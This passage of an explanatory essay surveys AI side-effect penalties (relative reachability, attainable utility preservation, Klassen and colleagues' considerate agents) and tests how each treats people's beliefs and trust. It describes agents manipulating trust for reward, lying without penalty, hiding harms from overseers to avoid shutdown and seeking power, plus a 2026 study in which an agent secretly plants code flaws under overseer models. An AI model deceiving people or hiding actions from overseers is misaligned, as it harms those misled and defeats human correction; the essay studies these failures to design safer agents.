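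$$d_w(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_{s \in S} w_s \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

In the undiscounted example, the penalty for an irreversible change is then the total weight of the states it rules out. Suppose the designer gives no weight to the four states in which the person doesn't know the weather. Of the other four, the two with trust get 0.45 each and the two without it get 0.05 each. The penalty is now 0.5 for breaking the vase, 0.9 for destroying trust, and zero for telling the person the weather. The penalty for destroying trust is still 0.9 after the agent has told the person the weather, so harmless talk no longer reduces it.

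The same weights would be wrong if the fact were the ending of a novel that the person is halfway through. In the state space, learning the ending looks the same as learning the weather, because in both cases one value changes and cannot change back. The difference is whether the person wants to know, so the weights for this penalty have to come from people. They could realistically be learned from feedback. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* describes a method by Saisubramanian and colleagues that learns a side-effect penalty from feedback and limits how much task performance the agent may give up to reduce side effects.

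Naiff and Goel (2023) argue in *Low-impact agency* that this kind of learning should be easier than learning human values in full. People may agree about how big a change is even when they disagree about whether it is good. If they disagree about its size, a cautious designer can use the highest estimate. This works for vases, but less well for beliefs. News of a grandchild's birth is a very big change for the person who hears it, so a weight based on size alone would make the agent reluctant to pass it on.

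Coarser features deal with trivia more simply. If nobody cares whether the person knows some fact, the designer can leave that knowledge out of the state, and the agent incurs no penalty for telling them. But Krakovna's criterion allows this only where people are indifferent. Most people would rather know the weather than not, so the state has to distinguish knowing it from not knowing it. With equal weights, an agent that tells someone the weather is then penalized for removing the situation in which they don't know it, even though people like that situation less. So for useful knowledge, the designer needs weights as well as good features.

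The choice of features also affects the weights. Suppose trust has seven levels, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments, and the agent can move it up and down freely until it reaches the lowest, where it stays. Destroying trust then makes six-sevenths of the states unreachable, so the penalty is 0.86 instead of 0.5. The penalty is larger only because the description has more levels, even though the person is the same.

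### Detail that nobody values

One objection is that a state detailed enough to describe minds will also contain a great deal that doesn't matter. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) treats this as the fundamental challenge for the approach. Whatever an AI does or doesn't do, particles end up in different places, and the differences grow with time.

Adding facts to the state causes trouble only if the agent can't avoid changing them. In a state made up of independent two-valued facts like those in the example, one irreversible change rules out half the states, however many facts there are. But suppose that crossing a room irreversibly alters ten details nobody cares about, such as the pattern of dust on the floor. An agent that walks around the vase then has a deviation of 0.9990, and one that walks through it has a deviation of 0.9995. The difference that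 should protect the vase has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.0005. Raising the penalty weight to make up for this would stop the agent from crossing the room at all. Including people's beliefs in the state would add many such details, since anyone who watches the agent cross the room will remember some of it.

Armstrong and Levinstein's remedy was to describe the world by millions or billions of varied, large-scale quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds count as the same if all these quantities match. The quantities need not be important, as long as an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. One could add people's answers to surveys. However, Naiff and Goel point out that large-scale changes aren't always important. If an AI's actions slightly shifted the orbits of the planets over a billion years,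 they would displace far more mass than killing everyone on Earth would. Naiff and Goel conclude that the choice of features has to depend on what people value, which is close to Krakovna's criterion.

Turner drew a more radical conclusion from problems of this kind in his 2019 essay *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*. One reader replied that any useful agent already has a representation that ignores air molecules and gives weight to people, so comparing states in that representation would provide a good measure of impact without extra work. Krakovna's hope for learned features is similar. But an agent's representation reflects what matters for the agent's goals. The reader's own example was an agent that gives people a lot of weight because it might have to kill them to achieve its goals. Such an agent would need to represent where people are and what they might do, but not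 necessarily what they would object to.

Another worry is the number of states, because people also have beliefs about what others know. *Design of a Solver for Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning* (2019) deals with plans in which an action can change the world, what other agents know about it, and what they know about each other's knowledge. Each layer multiplies the number of states. Twenty two-valued facts already give about a million states, and the exact version of relative reachability compares every state with every other. Sampling helps a good deal. Krakovna and colleagues estimated the future-task reward from ten possible tasks at a time. If a change rules out half of all states, a random sample of ten has less than a one in a thousand chance of missing all the lost ones. The number of states therefore doesn't make the approach unworkable, though the agent still has to estimate the reachability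 of each sampled state.

### An agent that can win trust back

In the eight-state example, the penalty would be zero if the agent could restore the person's trust whenever it liked, by apologizing, flattering or lying. After destroying trust, the agent could still reach all eight states, so the deviation would be zero. The penalty would stay at zero even if the agent never restored that trust and the person went on distrusting it indefinitely.

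Reachability measures the agent's own abilities, so the more an agent can undo, the smaller its penalty. Naiff and Goel call measures of this type indexical and note that a sufficiently powerful agent can have a large impact and still keep its ability to achieve goals. An agent persuasive enough to talk a person into any belief and out of it again can reach every combination of beliefs from every other, so it isn't penalized for changing them. Adding more mental-state variables doesn't help if the agent can control those as well.

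Discounting softens the result, because the agent then pays for the time that restoring trust would take. Suppose it would need k steps, and that breaking the vase, telling the person the weather and destroying trust take one step each. The deviation after destroying trust is

$$\frac{(1+\gamma_r)^2\,(1-\gamma_r^{\,k})}{8}$$

With the discount factor of 0.99 that Krakovna and colleagues used, the numbers are as follows.

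| Steps the agent needs to restore trust | Deviation after destroying it |
|---|---|
| It never can | 0.495 |
| 100 | 0.314 |
| 10 | 0.047 |
| 1 | 0.005 |

The person has lost the same trust in every row. The most persuasive agent receives about a hundredth of the penalty that a clumsy one does, although people have more reason to worry about the persuasive one.

The same thing happens with vases, where it seems acceptable. A robot that breaks a vase has done little harm if it can mend the vase perfectly in one step and does so. Trust is different because some ways of restoring it are worse than others. A person who trusts the agent again because of a clever lie is in the same recorded state as one who trusts it for good reasons.

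Weights can't fix this. Without discounting, every difference in the sum is zero, so the weighted sum is zero too. Coarser features don't help either, since an agent that can reach every state can also reach every group of states. With discounting, a designer could multiply the penalty for lost trust by a hundred to offset one-step persuasion, but would have to know how persuasive the agent is and keep raising the multiplier as the agent became more persuasive. Counting gains in reachability as well as losses might discourage an agent from acquiring new powers of persuasion, but it wouldn't restrain an agent that was persuasive from the start, because the baseline includes the same ability.

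Chen and colleagues' work shows that a planner can manipulate a person's trust to earn more reward. They computed a plan for a robot that would drop the wine glass nine times out of ten and that could fail on purpose. The robot reaches for the can first. If the person lets it go ahead, it infers that their trust is high and deliberately fails with the bottles, so that the person will step in before it gets to the glass. In simulation, this plan earned an average reward of −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a plan that maximized trust. The manipulation is arguably for the person's benefit, since the robot is bad with glasses. But if a robot can lower trust by failing and raise it again by succeeding, it would incur no undiscounted reachability penalty for either change, as long as it had enough objects left to work with.

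A defender of the view could add to the state a fact that persuasion cannot reverse, such as whether the agent has ever deceived the person. Deception would then carry a penalty of 0.5 again, however persuasive the agent was. But the designer would have to define deception and write a rule against it by hand, which is the kind of work that general penalties were meant to avoid. Recording every past event like this would make every action irreversible and bring back the problem of the dust.

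Another option is to keep the mental-state variables but compare their values directly instead of using reachability, as Armstrong and Levinstein's measure does. Distrust then counts for as long as it lasts, even if the agent could reverse it. They acknowledge that an extremely powerful AI could set the variables to any values. If the variables were survey answers, such an AI could get people to give the same answers as before. Computing reachability for the person instead of the agent changes the problem but doesn't remove it. Heitzig and Potham, whose measure does this, list strategic manipulation of people's beliefs among its possible effects.

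Preferences raise a difficulty that beliefs do not. Krakovna's criterion uses what people value to decide which differences the state should record, so an agent that can change what they value can also change which differences count. Suppose it persuades the vase's owner to stop caring about vases. The owner no longer sets tasks that involve the vase, and an agent that keeps learning its features from those tasks may eventually stop distinguishing an intact vase from a broken one. The agent would then incur no penalty for breaking the vase. Naiff and Goel mention a human parallel, in which people who lose their faith stop taking private blasphemy seriously. A designer could prevent this problem by fixing the features according to the owner's original preferences. But if the owner later loses interest in vases without the agent's influence, the penalty will still apply to breaking the vase.

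## The view that impact is a change in what can be attained

Alex Turner, who proposed attainable utility preservation, concluded that no description of the state would solve these problems, because the state is the wrong thing to measure. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, he argues that an event matters to someone when it changes how well they can get what they want.

### Large impacts with little physical change

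Turner had earlier tied impact to changes in the identity of objects, as when a plain vase becomes a red one. To test that rule, he gave himself three minutes to list counterexamples. His list includes losing your keys, failing a critical exam, having your heart broken, losing much of your memory of past events, and taking a pill that makes you think murder is fine. Few objects change in these cases. The rule also assigns a large impact to some changes that affect nobody, such as jumbling stars that nobody could ever reach. Kaj Sotala gave a similar example in a comment on the essay. Moving a pile of money from the moon to Alpha Centauri makes no difference to someone who wanted to spend it, because they couldn't get at it before either.

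Turner also argues that our sense of impact doesn't depend on how we describe the world. He considers someone who has forgotten what anything is made of, but can still go about their day, and who receives a $20,000 bonus. He predicts that the bonus would feel as big to them as to someone who knows about atoms. He accepts that something physical has to change for an event to matter, but most physical changes don't matter.

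This view is close to relative reachability with weights learned from people, since those weights reflect what people care about. Turner responds that the states are then an unnecessary step. His theory also gives sensible answers about the weather, trust and the novel. A storm warning matters because it lets a person stay dry. A person who stops trusting an agent loses whatever they could have done with its help, and a reader who wanted to be surprised by a novel loses that chance on learning the ending.

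The pill is a difficult case for the theory because it changes what a person wants. Someone who doesn't want to kill anyone has a lot to lose by taking it. But once it has worked, they may be able to get what they now want as easily as they could get what they wanted before. The theory counts this as a large impact only if impact is still measured by what the person wanted before taking the pill.

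Turner offered this as an account of why people find things important, not yet as a design. When a reader of *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* objected that an AI would need a detailed understanding of human values to calculate such impacts, Turner replied that the theory "is descriptive". Another reader, Matthew Barnett, thought the objection was weaker than it seemed. He reasoned that maximizing a slightly wrong objective can be catastrophic, but a penalty based on slightly wrong goals may still protect roughly the right things.

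### The agent as a stand-in for people

Turner's method measures what the agent can attain rather than what people can attain. In *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), the essay that introduced the method, he wrote that one could measure the utilities humanity can attain, but that this would be complicated and that using the agent's own attainable utilities as a proxy led to better behaviour.

Daniel Filan asked Turner about this in a 2021 interview on AXRP. When a robot breaks a vase, Filan said, the loss seems to be the owner's and not the robot's. He wondered whether the robot's abilities were easier to specify, and Turner agreed that this was a big part of the reason. A designer knows which actions a robot can take, so they can estimate how well it could pursue a goal, but Turner didn't know how to do the same for a human.

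He also argued that the proxy should protect people. If they can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do what they really want, then their loss is limited. For example, if the robot can still deliver 90% of what its owner wants, and the owner can still tell it to, then the owner has lost at most 10%. Turner added that this works only if the robot's abilities reflect the owner's interests, which isn't always true. A robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than its owner.

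The argument works better for vases than for beliefs. A robot that put the dishes in the wrong cupboard can still fetch them, so a person who asks for them loses almost nothing. But if a robot has misled someone about a medical result, that person may never ask for a correction, because they don't know anything is wrong. A robot also can't do some things for a person, such as remember their wedding.

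Turner's other reason for the proxy concerns power, meaning the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. He conjectured that badly specified goals tend to lead to catastrophe because the best way to pursue them is to gain power at people's expense. A penalty on the agent's own gains in ability would discourage this without any knowledge of human values, so the auxiliary goals wouldn't have to resemble human ones. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, as few as five random auxiliary functions prevented a side effect.

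A penalty based on random goals is less likely to count a broken heart. Turner distinguishes events that matter to agents in general, such as an asteroid strike, from events that matter only to agents with particular values. He imagines a robot that cares only about collecting pebbles. If it lived on Earth, an asteroid strike here would matter to it, but news that people were being tortured on another planet would not. An agent with randomly chosen goals has no more reason than this robot to be affected by someone's grief.

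### The price of persuasion

Suppose an agent that counts stock in a warehouse has one auxiliary goal, to get into a locked storeroom. The auxiliary reward is 1 for getting in and 0 otherwise, so the most the agent can attain is its discounted chance of getting in. This is 0.2 without the operator's key and 0.9 if the agent persuades the operator to lend it the key. The table compares four actions with doing nothing for one step, before any scaling.

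| What the agent does | Attainable after acting | Attainable after doing nothing | Penalty for any change | Penalty for losses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuades the operator at its only chance | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Persuades an operator it could persuade just as well one step later | 0.9 | 0.8964 | 0.0036 | 0 |
| Offends an operator who would have lent it the key one step later | 0.2 | 0.8964 | 0.6964 | 0.6964 |
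| Gives the operator a false belief that has nothing to do with the storeroom | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The first row assumes that the operator is about to leave for good. The agent has lost nothing by getting the key, so a measure of losses alone gives no penalty. Turner's measure counts gains as well, so it gives 0.7. However, this penalty is for access to the storeroom, not for changing the operator's mind. The agent would incur the same 0.7 whether it had lied to the operator, given them an honest reason, or found another way in that worked equally well.

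In the second row, the operator stays and is just as easy to persuade one step later, and waiting only delays everything that follows by one step. With a discount factor of 0.996, waiting is worth 0.996 × 0.9, or 0.8964. The penalty is about 0.004, roughly a two-hundredth of the first row's, although the operator's decision is the same. The formula treats persuading the operator like moving one square closer to a goal worth 0.9. As with reachability, an agent that can persuade the operator at any time gets almost no penalty for doing so.

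Inaction rollouts raise the penalty back to about 0.7 if the operator goes home during the idle steps. If the operator is still there at the end, the agent in the baseline can persuade them then, so the penalty is again about 0.004.

Trust counts in the third row, but only as far as it is useful to the agent. If the agent had no use for the key, it could offend the operator without penalty.

The entry in the last row is zero if the lie takes no longer than doing nothing and doesn't affect the agent's chances of getting into the storeroom. For instance, the agent might falsely tell the operator that a colleague has been mocking them. The operator could lose a friend over this, but the agent would receive no penalty.

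A designer could add the operator's belief to the state and draw random auxiliary rewards that depend on that belief. Suppose the operator can end up either believing the story or rejecting it, each outcome has a random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent collects the reward for the outcome it brings about. While the agent can still choose the outcome, it can attain the larger of the two rewards, which is 2/3 on average. Once the operator has permanently made up their mind, the agent can attain only the reward for that outcome, which is 1/2 on average. The lie now gets an average penalty of 1/6, but telling the truth would get the same penalty if it fixed the operator's belief just as firmly.

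The full formula divides the penalty by everything the agent could attain after doing nothing, so the penalty deters persuasion less when the agent could already attain more. If the storeroom is the only auxiliary goal and λ is 0.67, as in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the 0.7 in the first row becomes 2.3, more than twice the reward of 1 that their agents usually got for finishing a task. If there are 29 other auxiliary goals, each worth 0.2 whether or not the agent has the key, the penalty is only 0.08.

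### The threat of shutdown

People's opinions can also affect the penalty because people can switch the agent off. An agent can attain nothing after it shuts down, so anything that makes people more likely to switch it off changes what it can attain. *Towards a New Impact Measure* calls this an approval incentive. Suppose an agent can attain 0.9 while running, and some action would make its operator 10 percentage points more likely to shut it down. The penalty for that action is 0.09. The agent only needs to know how the operator is likely to react, not what the operator values.

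The incentive works only if the operator finds out, because the 0.09 disappears when the agent can do the same thing unnoticed. Turner wrote that an agent would cause small harms only if it was practically sure that people wouldn't discover them, and he listed concealment among the known ways to game the penalty.

His proposed solution, intent verification, checks whether each action makes the agent's main goal more attainable than doing nothing would. An action that fails gets a penalty of 1.01, which is slightly more than the main goal can be worth. Hiding a mess in the warehouse doesn't help count the stock, so the agent would leave the mess there. But if the operator would interrupt the count on seeing the mess, hiding it helps with the main goal and so passes the check. Intent verification therefore discourages concealment whose only purpose is to lower the penalty, but not deception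 that helps with the task.

### Measuring what people can attain

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued against replacing the proxy with a measure of what people can attain, even though Turner's theory is about people. He wrote that an agent penalized for changing what humans can attain would never help us do anything. Suppose a person has a 0.5 chance of getting home dry, and hearing the forecast would raise it to 0.9. An agent that tells them the forecast gets a penalty of 0.4, the same as for a lie that lowers their chance to 0.1. Shah expected the proxy to cause the same problem to the extent that the agent's abilities resemble ours.

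Turner replied that Shah might be overlooking the effect of approval. People are more likely to shut down an agent that does things they dislike, so the penalty doesn't treat good and bad changes alike. Shah agreed that this helped but thought it depended too much on circumstances. For example, the agent couldn't stop an asteroid from wiping out humanity, even if it knew people wanted it to.

One could also count only the person's losses. Turner counts gains to keep the agent from acquiring the ability to avoid correction, a reason that doesn't apply to the person. Telling the person the forecast would then carry no penalty, and the lie would still carry a penalty of 0.4. Shah's objection is a good reason not to penalize every change in what people can attain, but it doesn't rule out penalizing losses.

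John Wentworth's objection applies even if the penalty counts only losses. In a comment on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, he pointed out that what people want depends on their picture of the world, which may be wrong. Some people believe in ghosts and want the ghosts to be happy. If a penalty protects these people's belief that they can make the ghosts happy, it rewards deceit, because the agent only has to maintain that belief. If it protects their actual ability to do so, it isn't clear what that means, since there are no ghosts.

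Turner agreed and added an example. A driver is about to go off a cliff and hasn't realized it. If they keep thinking, they will notice, and their estimate of what they can attain will fall. An agent that has to keep that estimate from falling should distract them. Suppose the driver is 99% sure of getting home, but will certainly go over the edge unless someone warns them. After a warning, they would have a 60% chance of stopping in time and would know it. Judged by the driver's own estimate, the warning is a loss of 0.39 and the distraction is no loss, even though the warning raises the driver's real chances by 0.6.

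For cliffs and cupboards, the agent could use its own model of the world to work out what the person can really attain, but this doesn't help with ghosts. The calculation would have to account for what the driver doesn't know, as it would for the person in the kitchen.

In the same exchange, Turner conceded that the formalism wasn't ready to serve as an explicit objective, because researchers were still confused about related questions in the theory of agency. His method tries to avoid this problem by penalizing behaviour that would disempower people on a catastrophic scale. He hoped for an agent that doesn't obstruct people in practice, even though it isn't trying to avoid obstructing them. The method isn't meant to catch lies as small as one about a colleague, so its zero penalty for that lie isn't a failure by that standard. A designer who wants to prevent such lies still needs something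 else to do so.

By 2021, Turner was also less hopeful that limits on impact would make very powerful AI safe. He told AXRP that competition would push companies to keep raising the impact they allowed. He also said the approach didn't address inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system pursues the objective its designers gave it. Turner still made the method a central part of his 2022 dissertation, where he presents it as a way to build agents that have limited impact and don't seek power on their own.

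### Attainable utility in 2026

Researchers have since adapted the formula to language models. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, published in May 2026, William Overman and Mohsen Bayati keep the sum of absolute differences but replace attainable utilities with scores from "overseers". These are usually smaller language models that rate each action the agent is considering. The penalty compares each action's scores with those of a cautious baseline action, and the agent chooses the action with the highest value of its own score minus λ times the penalty. Overman and Bayati also adjust λ after every step:

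$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here ℓ is the harm the last action did, on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the average harm the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The agent becomes more cautious after a harmful action and less cautious after a harmless one. Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm eventually falls to α or below, provided that the baseline action is always harmless and that every other action gets some penalty. The proof therefore doesn't cover a harmful action, such as a lie, if every overseer scores it the same as the baseline.

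They tested this on 300 real software problems, with an agent that half the time had secret instructions to put a security flaw into its most thorough solution. Ten weaker models rated each solution, and the baseline was a minimal solution with no planted flaw. Without the penalty, the agent submitted a flawed solution 55% of the time and solved 29% of the problems. With the penalty and a target of 5% flawed submissions, it submitted a flawed solution 5.0% of the time and solved 14.3% of the problems. Always choosing the baseline would have solved 12%, so the agent gave up most of its advantage over the baseline to reach the target. The overseers looked for suspicious code, and the test did not involve anyone's beliefs.

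Overman and Bayati also compared their method with Turner's original one in a gridworld without people, where the auxiliary scores really are attainable utilities. An agent crosses a field inhabited by eight species whose numbers rise and fall with the seasons, and each auxiliary goal is to avoid harming one species. Both agents caused harm on about 23% of steps, but the agent with an adjustable λ earned a total reward of 70, while the agent with a fixed λ earned 62.

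The third test, which uses text adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, comes closest to taking people's minds into account. Five overseers rate each available action from 0 to 10. The Honesty Advocate considers truthfulness and transparency, the Autonomy Guardian considers respect for other people's autonomy and consent, and the Trust Keeper considers loyalty and kept promises. The other two cover harm and fairness. In one game, with a target of 10%, the rate of avoidable ethical violations fell from 21.5% to 10.9%, and the average reward fell from 54 to 49. In another, violations fell from 30% to 8.2%, and the agent kept 76% of its reward.

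These overseers rate what the agent does, and neither they nor the penalty records what any character believes. An overseer may infer from the story that a character will fall for a lie, but the method includes no check on whether the character did or still believes it later. The games also depend on human judgements that Turner had hoped to do without. Deception and manipulation count as violations because the benchmark's designers put them on a list of 13 categories.

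Overman and Bayati kept Turner's absolute difference, so when the score measures honesty, the penalty rises if an action is more honest than the baseline as well as if it is less honest. If the baseline action scores 6, an action that scores 9 because it reveals an awkward truth adds 3 to the penalty, and so does a lie that scores 3. In the games, the baseline is the action with the fewest violations, so few alternatives are likely to be much more honest. But if the baseline were staying silent, an agent could often incur a penalty for telling someone what they needed to know.

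## The view that the affected person's own knowledge must be modelled

One way to avoid penalizing an agent for telling people useful things is to measure how well those people can do afterwards. Toryn Klassen, Parand Alizadeh Alamdari and Sheila McIlraith, at the University of Toronto, have developed this idea with colleagues since 2021. Their agent estimates how well people will do after it has acted, and in later versions this estimate depends on what those people have been able to see.

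### Considerate agents

The first version left beliefs out. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, describe a world with two stages. The agent does its task and finishes, and then others act in whatever world it has left them. The agent doesn't know who they will be or what they will want, so the designer gives it a list of possible value functions. A value function V gives the total reward that someone can expect from each state onwards. When the agent finishes in state s′, it receives

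$$\alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\, V(s')$$

Here r₁ is the reward for the agent's own task, and P(V) is the probability that V is the right value function. Before the last step, the agent receives only the first term. The researchers call the two weights, α₁ and α₂, caring coefficients. The agent ignores everyone else if α₂ is zero and ignores its own task reward if α₁ is zero.

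The value functions in this formula can belong to people whose abilities differ from the agent's. If they all belong to the agent and there is no discounting, the formula reduces to the simplest version of the future-task reward.

In one of their gridworlds, two agents each have to build a box in a factory that has a single key. The first agent learns, while the second follows a fixed script. In this test, the two act at the same time, so the first agent receives α₂ times the other's reward as they go along. If α₂ is below 1/90 (about 0.011), the first agent keeps the key and scores −24, while the other can never finish and scores −123. With a slightly higher weight, the first agent spends one extra step returning the key, and the scores are −25 and −33. The behaviour changes at 1/90 because that step lowers the first agent's score by 1 and raises the other's by 90. If α₂ is above 1, the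 first agent lets the other go first, and the scores swap to −33 and −25.

Putting a high weight on another person's reward can make the agent meddle. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, give the example of Alice, who has a garden on the shortest path to an exit and loses 20 points if someone walks on her flowers. With a weight of 1 on Alice's reward, the agent goes around the garden. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to put up a fence, which forces another walker, Bob, to take the long way too. The right weight is hard to find because different people's rewards may be on very different scales.

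The formula also gives some agents a reason never to finish, because they receive the negative value of a bad outcome only when they finish. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and the agent has some way of finishing. The negative rewards from carrying on forever would then outweigh the negative value of any outcome.

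### False beliefs, ignorance and harmful truths

Klassen and colleagues extended this approach to epistemic side effects. They count a belief as knowledge only if it is true, so a person can lose knowledge without changing their mind. If someone secretly eats the chocolate cake in the fridge, you still believe that you will have cake after dinner, but you no longer know it.

They describe three kinds of harm. An agent can create a false belief by saying something untrue, by doing something that onlookers misinterpret, or by changing something while nobody is looking. It can leave a person ignorant, for instance by changing their password. It can also do harm by giving someone a true belief. Suppose that during a pandemic Bob wrongly thinks the mall is closed. His virtual assistant tells him it is open, so he goes there and gets infected. Telling someone about their own surprise party is a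 milder case.

Because of the third kind, a penalty on false beliefs alone would miss some of the harm. Klassen and colleagues instead count an effect as negative if it lowers the reward the person can expect. This definition is for a simple setting with one robot and one person, and they acknowledge that defining negative effects gets harder with many people whose goals conflict.

### Why the state is not enough

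The considerate agent's value functions depend only on the state. That works if everyone can see everything, but it fails in the kitchen where the robot has put the dishes in the utensil cupboard. Suppose that cupboard is five steps from the door. A person who watched the robot goes straight there and loses five points, while someone who didn't watch tries the dish cupboard first and loses twelve. The dishes are in the same place in both cases, so no single value for that state can be right for both people.

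The solution, which Klassen and colleagues take from work by Andrea Baisero and Christopher Amato, is to let the value depend on two things. V(h, s) is the reward a person can expect if the environment is in state s and they have made the observations h so far. The observations determine what the person will do, and the state determines what will happen when they do it. At the end of its task, the robot receives

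$$\alpha_1\, r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \gamma\,\alpha_2\;\mathbb{E}_{V\sim P}\big[V(h,s_{t+1})\big]$$

The expectation averages over the possible value functions, because the robot may not know what the person wants.

The earlier proof that a penalty cannot reflect what the state omits does not apply here, because two situations with the same recorded state can now have different values if the person has seen different things. In the example, the difference is seven points, and the robot multiplies it by α₂.

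This view also handles an agent that can win back trust at will. In the two-stage setting, the robot leaves before the person acts, so its ability to correct a false belief raises the person's expected reward only if it corrects the belief before leaving. In a household where the robot stays, the calculation would also have to predict whether the robot will correct the belief later.

### A cap on credit for improvements

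As it stands, the formula rewards the robot for helping as well as for avoiding harm. A robot with a large α₂ could neglect its cooking to rearrange the kitchen for the next person. For designers who want only to prevent harm, Klassen and colleagues suggest replacing the expected value with

$$\min\Big(\mathbb{E}_{V\sim P}\big[V(h,s_{t+1})\big],\; \mathbb{E}_{V\sim P}\big[V(\langle\rangle,s_0)\big]\Big)$$

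The second term is what the person could have expected before the robot acted and before they observed anything. The robot loses reward if it leaves the person worse off than that, but gains nothing by leaving them better off. Like a penalty on the person's losses alone, this penalizes harmful lies but not useful news. The cap on gains should also stop the robot from building Alice's fence, because Bob would have walked through the flowers anyway.

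The cap doesn't stop the robot from offsetting one effect with another. Suppose the person is equally likely to want dishes or utensils and would lose 10 points in either case. If the robot rearranges the kitchen so that they lose 4 points when they want dishes and 16 when they want utensils, the average is still −10, so the robot isn't penalized. The 2021 version applied the cap to each value function before averaging, which would give −13 because the gain for dishes no longer offsets the loss for utensils. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues noted that even their version might let an agent cause some harm and do just enough good to balance it.

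### Five experiments in a kitchen

Klassen and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid with two cupboards, an oven and a fridge. The robot cooks a meal and leaves, and then the person comes in. Whoever takes an action loses one point. The robot sees everything, but the person can't see into closed cupboards and didn't see what the robot did.

The experiment compared three robots. The first used the new reward, the second used an unmodified reward that covered only its own task, and the third took the person into account but assumed that they could see everything. The table shows how many points the person lost because of each robot's actions.

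| Experiment | What the person faces | New reward | Unmodified robot | Full observability assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wants the dishes, will check both cupboards | 0 | −7 | 0 |
| B | Wants the utensils, will check both cupboards | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| C | Wants the dishes, will check only one cupboard | 0 | Cannot finish | 0 |
| D | A wet floor with a warning sign | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| E | Expired food in a cupboard | 0 | −8 | −8 |

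In experiments A to C, the utensils start in the corner cupboard and the dishes in the right-hand one. The person believes they are still there. The robot needs both for cooking, and it assigns equal probability to the person wanting either one afterwards. With the new reward, the robot puts everything back where it was, which takes four extra steps.

In A, the person wants the dishes. The unmodified robot has put everything in the corner cupboard, so the person looks in the wrong place first and loses seven points. The robot that assumes full observability has put everything in the right-hand cupboard, which would be the most convenient place for someone who knew the things were there. This person happens to look there.

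In B, the person wants the utensils. The unmodified robot happens to have left them in the right place, but the full-observability robot sends the person to the wrong cupboard, which loses one point. Its action was meant to help, and would have done so if the person had known about it.

Experiment C is the same as A, except that the person gives up after checking one cupboard and the robot doesn't know this. After the unmodified robot has been in the kitchen, this person never finds the dishes and cannot complete their task. The new reward does well even though the robot's model of the person is wrong, because putting things back helps both people who give up and people who keep looking. The full-observability robot's score of zero is partly due to the choice of test. If this person had wanted the utensils, they would have looked only in the empty corner cupboard and failed.

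In D, the floor is wet, and the person can tell only from a sign in the middle of the kitchen. If the robot walks over the sign and knocks it down, the person slips and loses ten points. With the new reward, the robot goes around the sign and loses two points. The full-observability robot knocks the sign over. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith explain in *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, an earlier workshop version of the paper, that it does so because the imagined person can see that the floor is wet and doesn't need a sign.

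In Experiment E, a true belief harms the person. The person only wants to go to the fridge, but the right-hand cupboard contains expired food. If the robot leaves the door open, the person correctly concludes that there is food in the cupboard but can't see that it has expired. They lose three points by stopping to eat it and five by getting sick. Only the robot with the new reward closes the door.

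### What the researchers supplied by hand

The robots learned their own behaviour by trial and error, but they did not learn their model of the person. Klassen and colleagues wrote the person's possible policies by hand, worked out the corresponding values and chose the probabilities. They also designed the scenarios to illustrate the method. The results therefore show that the reward produces considerate behaviour when the robot already has a good enough model of the person.

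The experiments also made little use of the part of the formula that handles observations. The person sees nothing of the robot's work, so h is empty in all five. The new reward differs from the full-observability version because the imagined person acts on what they can see. None of the tests includes someone who watched part of what the robot did and drew the wrong conclusion, like the onlooker who sees you pick up your car keys.

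The robot's behaviour also depended on the weights, which the researchers set to 1 for α₁ and 4.01 for α₂. In A to C, the robot loses four points if it puts everything back. If it leaves everything in the corner cupboard, the person loses seven points when they want the dishes and none when they want the utensils, an average of 3.5. A robot that valued the person's steps exactly as much as its own would therefore not have put everything back. It would still have gone around the sign and closed the cupboard, because doing so loses it few points and prevents large losses.

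For larger problems, the workshop paper suggests that the robot could simulate the person. It would sample rewards that the person might have, use reinforcement learning to learn how someone with each reward and only the person's observations would act, and estimate the values from that. This assumes that the robot knows what the person can observe and that both can take equivalent actions. The simulated people would also act more or less optimally, unlike the person in experiment C. Klassen and colleagues leave another possibility, inferring the person's rewards from their behaviour, to future work.

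### False beliefs that cost nothing

The method never represents beliefs explicitly. The person's beliefs affect the result only through their actions, so a false belief that doesn't lower their reward adds no penalty. If the robot moves the dishes and the person then leaves town, the robot is not penalized for misleading them. Klassen and colleagues mention this limit and note that people may object to false beliefs as such. For the same reason, the method has trouble with a person whose goal is to find something out.

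The reward can even favour keeping people ignorant, because it doesn't distinguish between a person who is safe because they know something and one who is safe because they don't. The robot in experiment E protects the person by hiding the food. If it had been able to speak, it could have protected them equally well by telling them that the food had expired. Bob's assistant would likewise do best by letting him keep thinking that the mall is closed, unless it could also make him understand the danger. The workshop paper warns of a news app that censors bad news to avoid upsetting its readers.

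The reward also treats the person's goals as fixed. The list of possible value functions stays the same whatever the robot does, so the calculation cannot account for a change in what the person wants.

One could add a separate term for beliefs. The simplest would reward the robot for keeping the person's beliefs stable. Klassen and colleagues mention a 2020 paper on social robots that defined such a reward for other purposes, but they point out that keeping beliefs stable may be undesirable when the world is changing, as it was for the owner of the pink car.

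### Planning for true beliefs

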